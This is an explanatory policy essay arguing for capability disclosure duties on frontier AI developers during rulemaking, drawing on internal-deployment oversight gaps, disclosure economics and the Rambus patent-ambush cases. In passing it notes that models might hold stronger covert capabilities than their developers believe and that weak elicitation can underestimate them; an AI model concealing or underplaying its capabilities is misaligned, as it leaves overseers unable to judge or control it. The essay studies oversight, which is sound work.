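# Requiring AI developers to disclose hidden capabilities while rules are being written

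## What regulators cannot see, and why patents offer a comparison

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general ability yet reached. The companies that train such models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are called frontier developers, and governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write binding rules for them. In rulemaking, a public body gathers evidence, proposes a rule, takes comments and adopts a final text. For AI, much of that text depends on what the models can do. The regulator has to set a threshold above which obligations apply, decide which activities the rule covers, and choose the tests that developers must run. Outdated information about the models can lead the regulator to get any of these decisions wrong, and developers learn what their newest models can do before the regulator does.

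A capability is something a model can do when a user prompts it well, equips it with tools and gives it enough computing power, whether or not the developer offers it to customers. An undisclosed model is one that the public and the regulator do not know about, even if its developer already uses it internally. A model that outsiders know about but cannot use is merely unreleased. A capability disclosure duty would legally require a developer to tell a regulator about capabilities relevant to a rule the regulator is writing.

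In autumn 2026, outsiders learned of some of the abilities of unreleased AI models when OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish results. In October OpenAI posted solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, produced with the help of an unreleased model. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites both results as public displays of the power of such models.

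### The circular problem

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces what regulators cannot see to internal deployment, making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. When a company sells a model, users report on it and researchers, journalists and competitors study it, so a regulator hears about the model whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use produces none of this information. The internal version may also be more capable. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they can connect a model to private code or let it launch training runs.

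Ordinarily, an agency determines that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, compels the company to hand over information, assesses compliance and then enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that for internal AI systems this process fails at the first step. To establish jurisdiction, the agency must know how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and how staff use it, but it cannot compel the company to reveal those facts until it has established jurisdiction. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that would let officials request code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its behaviour), but officials would first have to know which company to ask. A company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of the bill's duty to participate,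 and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, already comes close to this position. According to *Under the Radar*, a think-tank paper from the America First Policy Institute that covers events up to the end of June 2026, the US government has no visibility into the company because it has never released a model.

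Kwon and Casper write mainly about enforcing existing rules. While a rule is still being written, the regulator has not settled which models it will cover, and the rule binds nobody. The regulator therefore depends on what developers volunteer, unless another law lets it demand information, as a few AI statutes now partly do. Other industries have avoided this dependence. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

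### How far internal models are ahead

The America First Policy Institute put undisclosed models about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. It attributes this gap to the weeks developers spend preparing a trained model for release, when they train it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run and improve its performance on important tasks. The gap can be longer, as when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because developers now give some models to selected partners, such as cybersecurity teams, before releasing them publicly. It does not explain how it arrived at two months, so the figure is best taken as an informed estimate.

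No institution appears to have published a newer figure measured in months, but later evidence describes the difference in ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed Model 2, which its staff "heavily used" and which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its best released model. 吕's *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the scores. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on an internal test of 449 real research problems from Anthropic's work. On the company's version of a broader capability index, Model 2 led by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2.

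By those numbers, the gap in August was moderate, but accounts from the autumn suggest a larger one. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates spoke to Mills, and sources described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as "far more powerful" than the public ones. These sources are anonymous and many are worried about safety, so their wording is weaker evidence than a score, though the mathematical results also suggest a larger gap. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the commercial value of such a lead. Sottiaux said the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months.

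Months may also be a poor measure of the gap between internal and public models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that as AI speeds up AI research, the same delay will correspond to a larger difference in ability. He also expects the delay to grow, because the safeguards, customer interfaces and legal work needed for a public release take effort away from building the next model. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* likewise warns that two months of inside information could become far more significant than it is now, but says the delay could either shrink or grow.

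Rulemakings usually last many months, so a model that is two months ahead will be public before the rule is final if the developer releases it. But developers may not release every model. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and some people inside the companies favour keeping future frontier models internal altogether. Even when a model is released, the developer will usually have a newer internal one by the time the comment period closes.

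None of this is evidence of strategic concealment, which means withholding or misdescribing a known capability in order to influence a rule or decision. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a model private, such as trade secrets and unfinished safety work, and they sometimes have reasons to advertise it. 吕 reads Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2, shortly before its stock-market listing, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier.

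### Standards and hidden patents

Industries that write technical standards have long dealt with participants who know something the rest of the group does not. A standard is a common specification, such as Wi-Fi or USB, that lets devices from different manufacturers work together. Firms usually write it jointly in a standards body. *Technical Standards* (Contreras, 2022) explains that many features of a standard can be patented, and that a patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it or taking a licence. Once manufacturers have invested in products that follow the standard, switching to another design may cost them too much. This lock-in lets the owner of an essential patent charge more than the invention is worth.

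In a patent ambush, a company hides a relevant patent while a standard is being prepared, then demands royalties after the standard is adopted. US competition authorities accused the memory-chip designer Rambus of doing this. Suppose makers of electric bicycles want a common charging plug, and can choose either a latch or a magnet that costs five cents more per plug. One of them owns a patent on the latch and doesn't tell the others. The group chooses the latch, and every factory buys tools to make it. Had the others known about the patent, they would have paid at most five cents per plug for a licence, because at any higher price the magnet would have been cheaper. Switching to the magnet would now cost a further two dollars per plug in new tools, so the owner can reveal the patent and demand up to $2.05 per plug, of which two dollars comes from the lock-in alone.

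Many standards bodies therefore require members to disclose essential patents, generally before the body approves the standard. Contreras notes that early disclosure allows the group to pick another technology, redraft the standard to avoid the patent or seek a licence. Many bodies also require a RAND commitment, a promise to license the patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (FRAND adds the word "fair").

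### Matching patents to capabilities

Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, not with standard-setting. No published work appears to develop the patent comparison for AI, so the comparison below is an inference from two separate literatures.

| Setting a standard | Writing an AI rule |
|---|---|
| Standards body and draft standard | Regulator and proposed rule |
| Essential patent | Capability that bears on the rule |
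| Member that stays silent about its patent | Developer that stays silent about its capability |
| Lock-in after manufacturers invest | Time and effort needed to amend a final rule |
| Royalty above the patent's earlier worth | Costs and restrictions that a developer escapes under a laxer rule |

In both settings, a group makes a choice that is hard to reverse, and one participant knows a fact that would change the choice and profits if it comes out late. A regulator who learns of a capability before the rule is final can easily lower a threshold or add a test, much as the bicycle makers could have switched to the magnet.

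The patent comparison is weakest on what there is to disclose. A patent is a written document with an owner and a date, and a court can establish years later that a firm held it when the standards body met. A capability has to be measured, and the result depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that the test does not underestimate it. Better prompts or new tools can raise the result without changing the model. Even careful measurements can conflict. On the research test that 吕 describes, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5, but Anthropic's capability index ranked Mythos 5 higher. Anthropic also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The evaluation organisation METR has had similar difficulty with public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving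 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Experts with good access can disagree about what results mean. Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research progress, one of the warning thresholds in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers had seen extensive non-public data. A regulator reading the public record would have seen much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic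 said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Patents also involve some uncertainty. The National Academies' *SEP Disclosure and Information Transparency*, a chapter on the rules of standards bodies, explains that nobody can know for certain which patents are essential until the standard is final. A capability's relevance likewise depends on a rule that is still changing. The patent owner, however, at least has a fixed text to compare with each draft of the standard.

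The harm also differs. The owner of a hidden patent can charge other firms, which know what they are paying and have a strong reason to sue. When a developer hides a capability, the rule ends up too weak, and this harms members of the public who may never learn of it. A court can remove the gain from hiding a patent by refusing to enforce it. Nobody can cancel a capability in this way, so the regulator has to reopen the rule or find another penalty.

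### Known, suspected and unknown capabilities

A developer may fail to disclose a capability because it is deliberately hiding it, because it suspects the capability exists but has not tested for it, or because it does not know the capability exists. These situations call for different duties.

A capability is known and hidden when the developer has test results showing it, or has watched its staff use the model for the task, and withholds or misdescribes what it found. The patent comparison fits this case best because standards bodies usually base their disclosure rules on what participants are reasonably aware of, and a developer's internal evaluations and usage records could similarly show what it knew.

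A capability is suspected but untested when staff have grounds to think the model has it, but nobody has seriously tested for it. Patent rules are lenient about such gaps in knowledge. According to the National Academies, none of the standards bodies it surveyed requires members to search their own patents. Some do require good faith, which a company violates if it deliberately sends delegates who are unaware of the relevant patents. A developer could do the equivalent by skipping an evaluation, or running it with weak elicitation, to avoid producing an awkward result. If the duty to disclose covered only actual knowledge, the developer would then have nothing to report. But if developers also had a duty to search, a regulator would have to specify how much testing is enough, because a company can finish searching its patents, while there is always another prompt or tool to try on a model.

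Some capabilities are unknown even to the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. No penalty can make a developer report what it has not discovered. But a developer may discover such a capability halfway through a rulemaking, after truthfully telling the regulator that it knew of nothing relevant. Unless the disclosure duty requires it to update that answer, it can then stay silent without breaking any rule.

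## Economic theory and experiments: when firms reveal information and when they hide it

A developer that discovers a relevant capability during a rulemaking gains from keeping quiet only if the regulator does not hold the silence against it. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when a listener should treat silence as a sign of bad news. They found that under certain conditions, nearly everyone with private information ends up revealing it, even when no law requires them to. Most of those conditions do not hold for AI capabilities.

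### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a single seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who do not. The seller may be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim afterwards at no cost. Grossman's example is a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. A seller with seven apples could charge more by saying "at least seven" than by saying "at least six", so buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that the box holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

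The argument works for any kind of quality. A seller can always prove an item's exact quality and collect the matching price. If sellers of different qualities all made the same vague statement, buyers would pay less than the best item was worth, so its seller would do better by proving its quality. The price for the remaining group would then fall, giving the next-best seller the same reason to prove quality. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst item is silent, and buyers can then tell what that seller has. Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and under these assumptions it would add nothing.

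Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party chooses what data to give a decision-maker. One of Milgrom's examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information a firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom's conditions for this result are that communication costs nothing and that the regulator can detect any withholding.

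Neither economist wrote about AI, but a simple example shows how the argument could apply to it. Suppose there are five developers, whose best models are at capability levels 1 to 5, one at each level. The regulator knows this but does not know which developer is at which level. It sets the strictness of each developer's obligations to match the level it expects that developer's model to have, and every developer wants the least strict obligations possible. If all five stay silent, the regulator expects each model to be at the average level, 3.

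Now suppose that developers can prove their levels. The developer at level 1 does so first, and the strictness it faces falls from 3 to 1. The four silent developers have an average level of 3.5, so the developer at level 2 gains by proving its level too. The average of the remaining three is 4, so the developer at level 3 also gains by proving its level. That leaves two developers with an average of 4.5, and the developer at level 4 gains in the same way. Only the developer at level 5 is still silent, and the regulator knows its level.

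### Proving that a model cannot do something

An apple seller can prove that a box holds a lot of apples by showing them. A developer that wants a lenient rule has to prove that its model can do very little, which is harder to show. If the model does a task, that proves it can. But if it fails, the regulator cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test did too little to draw it out.

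Suppose a developer can prove only that its model reaches at least a certain level. The developer at level 1 has nothing useful to prove. Demonstrating level 2 would rule out level 1, but developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 could give the same demonstration, so the regulator's estimate would rise from 3 to 3.5. Since any demonstration would lead to a stricter rule, all five developers stay silent and the regulator sets strictness at 3 for each of them.

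| Capability level | Strictness if developers can prove their exact level | Strictness if they cannot prove absence | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Loses 2 points |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Loses 1 point |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Gains 1 point |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Gains 2 points |

The developers' gains and losses cancel out, but the public is worse off because the most capable model gets a rule that is too weak for it. Extreme scepticism would not solve the problem. If the regulator set strictness at 5 for every silent developer, the developer at level 1 would face a rule four points too strict and could not show this.

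The example suggests that less capable developers should favour a duty to disclose capabilities and that the most capable should oppose it. This is an inference from the theory, and no source here tests it against developers' lobbying. If the law made developers at higher levels report what their models could do, the regulator could again take silence as a sign of a weaker model. But the duty would help the developer at level 1 only if the regulator could catch false reports, since otherwise the developer at level 5 would keep quiet as before. For a small developer, the cost of reporting might also exceed the benefit of a more lenient rule. And some developers want investors to know how capable their models are, even if regulators find out too.

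Grossman's article describes a partial solution to the problem of proof. When buyers cannot check quality directly, such as how well a car is built, the seller can offer a warranty against something they will notice, such as a breakdown. If badly built cars break down more often, the warranty costs more for the seller of a bad car. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. A developer could similarly agree to pay a large sum if its model turned out to have a capability the developer had denied. However, outsiders may never learn about a capability that the developer uses only internally. Even an honest developer might refuse to make the promise, for fear that somebody would later find a prompt that revealed a capability the developer had missed.

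### Innocent reasons for silence

Unravelling can stop even when firms can prove everything they know. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye considered the case where investors do not know whether a company's managers have any information to share. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

To see how much this protects a developer, suppose there are ten developers, two at each level, and that they can again prove their exact levels. At each level, one developer has tested its model and the other has not, and the regulator does not know which. The five that have not tested have nothing to report. Of the five that have, the developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 prove their levels, while those at levels 4 and 5 stay silent. The seven silent developers have an average level of about 3.4, so the developer that knows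 its model is at level 5 gets a rule that is about 1.6 points too lenient, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from developers that do not know their levels.

The regulator may not know that an undisclosed model exists, which violates Milgrom's condition that the regulator can detect withholding. This also suggests, again as an inference, that requiring developers to report which models exist and which tests they have run would be useful even before they reported any results. A developer that had run tests would then have to make a false statement to pass as one that had not.

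The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia had identified another reason for silence in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983): information that persuades investors may also help competitors. If proving its level gives away secrets worth as much to each of the five developers as 1.25 points of strictness, the developer at level 1 still comes forward, because its total burden of strictness and lost secrets is 2.25, compared with 3 if it stays silent. The developer at level 2 also comes forward, since its burden is 3.25 instead of 3.5. The developer at level 3 stays silent, because its burden would be 4.25 if it proved its level and only 4 if it didn't. Unravelling stops there, and the regulator cannot tell the top three developers apart.

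AI developers do risk helping competitors when they disclose information, and Anthropic cited this risk to justify its redactions to METR's assessment. If a developer can report to a regulator in confidence, its competitors learn less and it has less reason to stay silent. But confidentiality doesn't remove the developer's incentive to hide information from the regulator in order to get a lenient rule.

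### How people interpret silence in an experiment

Unravelling also depends on the listener drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people do this. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender is silent.

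In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they believed about each other. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. This suggests that senders withheld numbers because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough, rather than because they misunderstood the game.

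Experiments with students playing for small sums can show that people do not automatically treat silence as bad news, even in a game with simple rules and five possible numbers, but not how far a regulator would underestimate a silent company. A regulator has experts and months to think, and it may know the company's record. But participants did worst without repeated feedback, and regulators rarely get much of it. An agency may write only one major rule on a subject in several years, and it may never find out what companies kept from it.

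### When a whole industry stays silent

In the examples above, the regulator sets a separate level of strictness for each developer. Regulators more often write one rule for a whole industry, so one firm's disclosure may lead to a stricter rule for all of them. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, argue that firms therefore have a shared interest in silence, but that any one of them can break it. They illustrate this with two games between Firm A and Firm B. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

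| What the firms do | Both firms prefer silence | Firm B gains by speaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A reveals | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When both firms prefer silence, neither gains by breaking it, because a firm that reveals alone gets 8 instead of 10. In the other game, B does better by revealing whatever A does: it gets 11 instead of 10 if A stays silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A reveals. A can foresee this, so it also reveals and gets 4 instead of 0. Both firms end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, but the regulator gets the information. Even when both firms prefer silence, one may reveal because it suspects that the other would gain by revealing.

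The regulator can look for a firm in B's position. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), propellants that damage the ozone layer. Few of S.C. Johnson's sprays contained CFCs, and the company had had a water-based alternative for two decades. It announced that it would stop using CFCs altogether, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. If no such firm exists, the regulator can create one by rewarding disclosure. For example, if B would get only 9 by speaking alone, a reward worth two points would be enough to persuade it to speak.

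This approach probably works less well for AI capabilities than it did for aerosols. S.C. Johnson's experience applied to its competitors, because they could use water-based propellants too. A less capable developer can tell a regulator what its own models do and how fast the field is moving, but it doesn't know what a competitor's undisclosed model can do.

A competitor's employees know what the company is hiding, and their interests can differ from the company's. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that tobacco companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes. Its chemists repeated tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The agency learned far more from current and former employees, one of whom confirmed that companies could make tobacco without nicotine. Patent applications also helped, because the companies had boasted in them about their methods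 of controlling nicotine. The Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, but the information was accurate. An AI regulator could compare what developers tell it with what they tell investors and customers.

Firms and employees that talk to regulators risk retaliation. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors sometimes tried to delay its new construction after it cooperated with officials. Their article therefore recommends private, informal conversations, in which a regulator can protect its sources, ask follow-up questions and reward firms that help. Public comment periods do less to bring out unwelcome facts. The article cites a study by the political scientist William West of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them. New evidence from public comments substantially influenced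 only one of the changes, while informal political processes accounted for fourteen.

The article acknowledges that private conversations can also leave a regulator too close to the firms it oversees. It suggests, among other things, keeping records of the conversations secret for three to five years and then publishing them. A regulator also cannot base a rule on private information alone. US agencies have to justify their rules with evidence on the public record, so an official who suspects that a silent company is hiding something still has to find evidence. The article supports its advice with examples and interviews but does not measure how often each method succeeds.

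### What mandatory reporting misses

A legal duty to report has a clear advantage over voluntary disclosure because the regulator also hears from firms with unfavourable information. Coglianese and colleagues still recommend looking for willing sources first when there is time, because demanding information can turn a firm into an opponent. They identify three weaknesses in mandatory reporting. First, information demands are politically unpopular, and a US agency needs White House approval to put identical questions to more than ten companies. Second, the regulator has to know enough to ask the right questions, since firms seldom volunteer more than the law requires. Third, it is hard to tell whether an answer is complete, because a firm that leaves something out may be hiding information or may have none.

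Regulators can miss a lot of information even when the law requires companies to disclose it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the studies they had conducted on toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty, companies submitted 11,000 old studies that they had not previously disclosed. Some companies said they had found the law unclear and had not meant to hide anything, so the total does not show how many studies were deliberately concealed.

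The amnesty could only uncover chemical studies that companies had already done. Coglianese and colleagues note that firms may have an interest in "withholding or not even generating information" that would help a government regulate them. They describe ignorance as a virtue for a firm when knowledge would create pressure for costly changes.

A duty to report only known capabilities would give AI developers the same reason not to test. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model is at level 4 or 5, with equal probability. If it tests the model properly and reports the result, the regulator will set strictness at 4.5 on average. If it does not test, it can truthfully report that it has no results. A regulator that doesn't know of the suspicion treats the model as average and sets strictness at 3. A developer that expects a low result also has little reason to test if the regulator will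 not accept the result as proof. Heavier penalties for hiding results, which deterrence theory would otherwise recommend, make testing even less attractive.

Developers have other reasons to test their models, since they need to know what they can sell and which model to use in their own research. Staff who work with a model every day also learn much of what it can do without a formal test. The incentive not to test is therefore probably strongest for capabilities that have little commercial value but could lead to strict rules, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

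A regulator could weaken this incentive by treating an untested model as if it were at level 5. The developer that suspects level 4 or 5 would then prefer to test, since an average result of 4.5 is better for it than 5. A developer with a weaker model would also have a reason to test, but only if the regulator accepted low results. To accept them safely, the regulator would have to judge how hard the developer had tried to get high ones.

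## The Rambus cases: what happens when a disclosure duty is vague

A legal duty to disclose helps only if a court can tell what it covers. In the 1990s the memory-chip designer Rambus sat on a standards committee, kept quiet about patents it was pursuing and later demanded royalties from much of the industry. A jury found that Rambus had committed fraud, and a US federal agency unanimously found that it had acted deceptively, but appeals courts overturned both decisions. The fraud verdict failed because the committee's written policy was too vague and too narrow to cover most of what Rambus had hidden. The agency lost because it could not prove what the committee would have done if it had known.

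### From the 1990 application to the royalty demands

Michael Farmwald and Mark Horowitz founded Rambus in March 1990 to sell a faster design for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. The company made no chips and planned to earn its income from royalties. In April 1990 it filed a patent application with 62 pages of description, 15 drawings and 150 claims, according to a 2008 opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

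In a patent application, the description explains the invention, and the claims define what other people may not do without a licence. While the application is pending, the applicant can rewrite the claims or file further applications with the same description. A new claim gets the original filing date if the original description supports it. Suppose an inventor files an application in 1990 that describes a charging plug with a latch but claims only the cable. Bicycle makers adopt the latch as their standard in 1993, and the inventor adds a claim to the latch in 1997. The new claim has the 1990 date, so the makers cannot defeat it by showing that they adopted the latch before the inventor claimed it.

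The Joint Electron Device Engineering Council (JEDEC) was then writing standards for computer memory. Rambus attended a meeting as a guest in December 1991 and joined in February 1992. JEDEC's committee was working on a standard for synchronous DRAM (SDRAM), which runs in step with the computer's clock, and JEDEC gave it final approval in May 1993. The standard included two features that Rambus later said its patents covered. One sets how long a chip waits before delivering data, and the other sets how much data it delivers at a time.

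Pamela Jones Harbour, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, used Rambus's internal documents to trace year by year what the company was doing in the meantime. Her account, in the agency's 2006 decision *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc*, describes a June 1992 business plan to work out which patent claims would cover SDRAM, file them by the end of September and then inform manufacturers. Rambus worked on the claims but did not inform the manufacturers. On a ballot that summer, JEDEC asked members whether they knew of relevant patents. Rambus voted against the two features on technical grounds, without mentioning that it was drafting claims to cover them. A week before the standard's final approval, it filed an amendment that one of its engineers described as "directed against SDRAMs".

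JEDEC then turned to a faster successor, double data rate (DDR) SDRAM. In October 1995 it surveyed members about possible features, including sending data twice per clock cycle and adding circuits to keep each chip in time with the clock. Rambus had amended a patent application to claim the timing circuits a week before it received the survey. It did not respond to the survey. Its representative, Richard Crisp, had advised in May that there was no sense in alerting JEDEC to "a potential problem they can easily work around".

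Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting in December 1995, after lawyers had warned that its participation might make its patents harder to enforce. It formally resigned in June 1996 and sent JEDEC a list of its patents that left out the only issued patent Rambus believed covered JEDEC's work. Crisp kept receiving reports about that work from sources with nicknames like "deep throat" and "secret squirrel", and Rambus used the information to amend its applications. In February 1997 its chief executive told colleagues not to warn customers that DDR might infringe, because "our leverage is better to wait".

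In 1999 JEDEC's board approved the DDR standard, which included all four features. That year Rambus began telling manufacturers that they were infringing its patents. Some bought licences and others went to court. According to the D.C. Circuit, 90% of DRAM production followed the two standards.

### The fraud verdict and its reversal

In 2000 Rambus sued the German chipmaker Infineon over four patents, all from applications it had filed after leaving JEDEC. Infineon countersued for fraud, and a jury in Virginia found that Rambus had committed it during work on both the SDRAM and DDR standards. The trial judge let the SDRAM verdict stand but set aside the DDR verdict, because Rambus had left before work on DDR officially began. In 2003 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, overturned the SDRAM verdict too, by two votes to one.

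Under Virginia law, silence is fraud only if the silent party had a duty to speak, so the judges had to work out what JEDEC's members owed one another. Under JEDEC's manual, committees were to avoid patented technology unless they knew what the patent covered and could get a licence on reasonable terms, and committee chairs were to remind members of their obligation to report relevant patents and pending patents. But the majority found no text in which members themselves agreed to disclose anything. It still accepted that a duty existed, because members had behaved as if there were one.

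Rader (2003), writing for the majority in *Rambus Inc. v. Infineon Technologies AG*, defined JEDEC members' duty to disclose narrowly. Members had to disclose a patent or application only if anyone following the standard would reasonably expect to need a licence under its claims. The duty began when formal work on that standard started, and it did not cover plans to file or amend applications. Rader pointed out that JEDEC's tracking list held only sixty patents and five applications from more than fifty companies, far fewer than expected if members had felt bound to report everything loosely related to their work.

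Under this definition, Rambus had broken no duty. The majority found that none of the claims Rambus had pending while it was a member covered the SDRAM standard. Several required a type of shared data line that the standard did not use. Rambus's staff had thought that the claims did cover SDRAM, but Rader held that their belief was irrelevant because the duty depended on what the claims actually covered. Rambus had no duty regarding DDR because formal work on that standard began in December 1996, six months after Rambus resigned.

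Rambus had also disclosed one patent to the committee, in September 1993. The patent had substantially the same description as Rambus's undisclosed applications. Infineon's representative read it and concluded that it had nothing to do with the standard. JEDEC's members therefore had the technical text from which Rambus would later draw its claims, but they did not know which parts Rambus meant to claim.

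Rader criticised Rambus's business ethics but blamed the outcome on JEDEC, whose policy had "a staggering lack of defining details". He wrote that to support a fraud verdict, a policy must clearly define "what, when, how, and to whom the members must disclose". He added that JEDEC could have written a broader duty, and that stretching a vague one afterward would discourage companies from joining standards bodies.

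Judge Prost dissented. The manual referred to patents and applications that "might be involved in the work they are undertaking", and Prost thought a jury could reasonably take this to cover more than claims that matched the final standard. JEDEC's committee chairman had testified that members could not attend meetings and then write claims on what they had heard. Prost also cited evidence that Rambus had adopted a document policy in 1998 partly to get rid of papers that might hurt it in court. Under the majority's test, a court would have to analyze each patent claim in full technical detail before deciding whether anyone had committed fraud.

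Prost had a good argument that the evidence was strong enough for the verdict to stand. But experienced judges read the same manual and disagreed about what it required, which supports Rader's complaint about how it was drafted.

### The FTC's finding of deception

The FTC brought its own case in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it in 2004, but the commissioners unanimously reversed that decision in July 2006. Commissioner Harbour conceded that JEDEC's policies were "not a model of clarity". The commissioners therefore asked whether Rambus's conduct as a whole would mislead members who expected one another to act in good faith, instead of whether it had broken a particular rule.

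They found that it would. In 1992 the head of a JEDEC task group asked Crisp whether Rambus wanted to comment on possible patents on a chip design, and Crisp only shook his head. In 1995, when members asked about patents on a different memory technology, Rambus gave an evasive written answer, and Crisp reminded them that the company had disclosed a patent before. Harbour also explained why the agency could reach a different result from the Federal Circuit. The agency had to show only that deception was more likely than not, while Virginia law required clear and convincing evidence of fraud. It had also heard from about 30 industry witnesses outside Rambus, while the Federal Circuit's record had testimony from only two who were not from Rambus or Infineon.

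The FTC's lawyers then asked for an order barring Rambus from collecting any royalties on products that followed the two standards. The commissioners chose a milder remedy by three votes to two. The order, which the FTC announced in February 2007, let Rambus charge at most 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR for three years, and nothing after that. The SDRAM rate was half the DDR rate because SDRAM used two of the four technologies. Rambus also had to employ an FTC-approved compliance officer to make sure it disclosed its patents to standards bodies.

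The majority rejected a royalty-free order because it was not convinced that JEDEC would have avoided Rambus's technologies if it had known about the patents. Majoras's *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy* cites evidence on both sides. JEDEC's minutes recorded that the committee would be "reluctant" to approve a proposal it knew to be patented. Yet in the early 1990s it had accepted patented technology from Texas Instruments, Motorola and Digital Equipment after each company promised acceptable licence terms. The FTC's lawyers had not compared the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and Rambus's own comparison was unreliable. Majoras concluded that the FTC could "neither confirm nor reject" the possibility that JEDEC would have preferred Rambus's technologies even with a reasonable royalty.

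### Why the FTC lost on appeal

That admission cost the FTC its case. The D.C. Circuit set aside the agency's orders in April 2008. The FTC had relied entirely on a charge of monopolisation, and Judge Williams, in the opinion that WIPO reproduces, reasoned as follows:

1. US law allows a company to have a monopoly. It forbids a company to gain one through conduct that harms the competitive process, and the government has to prove that harm.
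2. According to the FTC, if Rambus had disclosed its patents, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or have demanded a RAND commitment. The agency could not say which was more likely.
3. If JEDEC would have chosen other technologies, Rambus's silence kept competitors out of the standard. The court assumed that this would count as monopolisation.
4. If JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technologies anyway, the silence only allowed Rambus to charge more. Competing technologies would have lost in any case, so Rambus did not harm competition by hiding its patents.
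5. The FTC had not ruled out that JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technologies anyway, so it had not proved monopolisation.

In the earlier example of the electric bicycle plug, the magnet cost five cents more than the patented latch. The verdict depends on what the patent's owner would have accepted if it had disclosed the patent at the start. If it would have accepted four cents, the group would still have chosen the latch, so the owner's silence changed only the price and the owner is not guilty of monopolisation. If it would have insisted on ten cents, the group would have chosen the magnet, so the owner's silence shut out a competitor. In both cases, the bicycle makers end up paying as much as $2.05 per plug.

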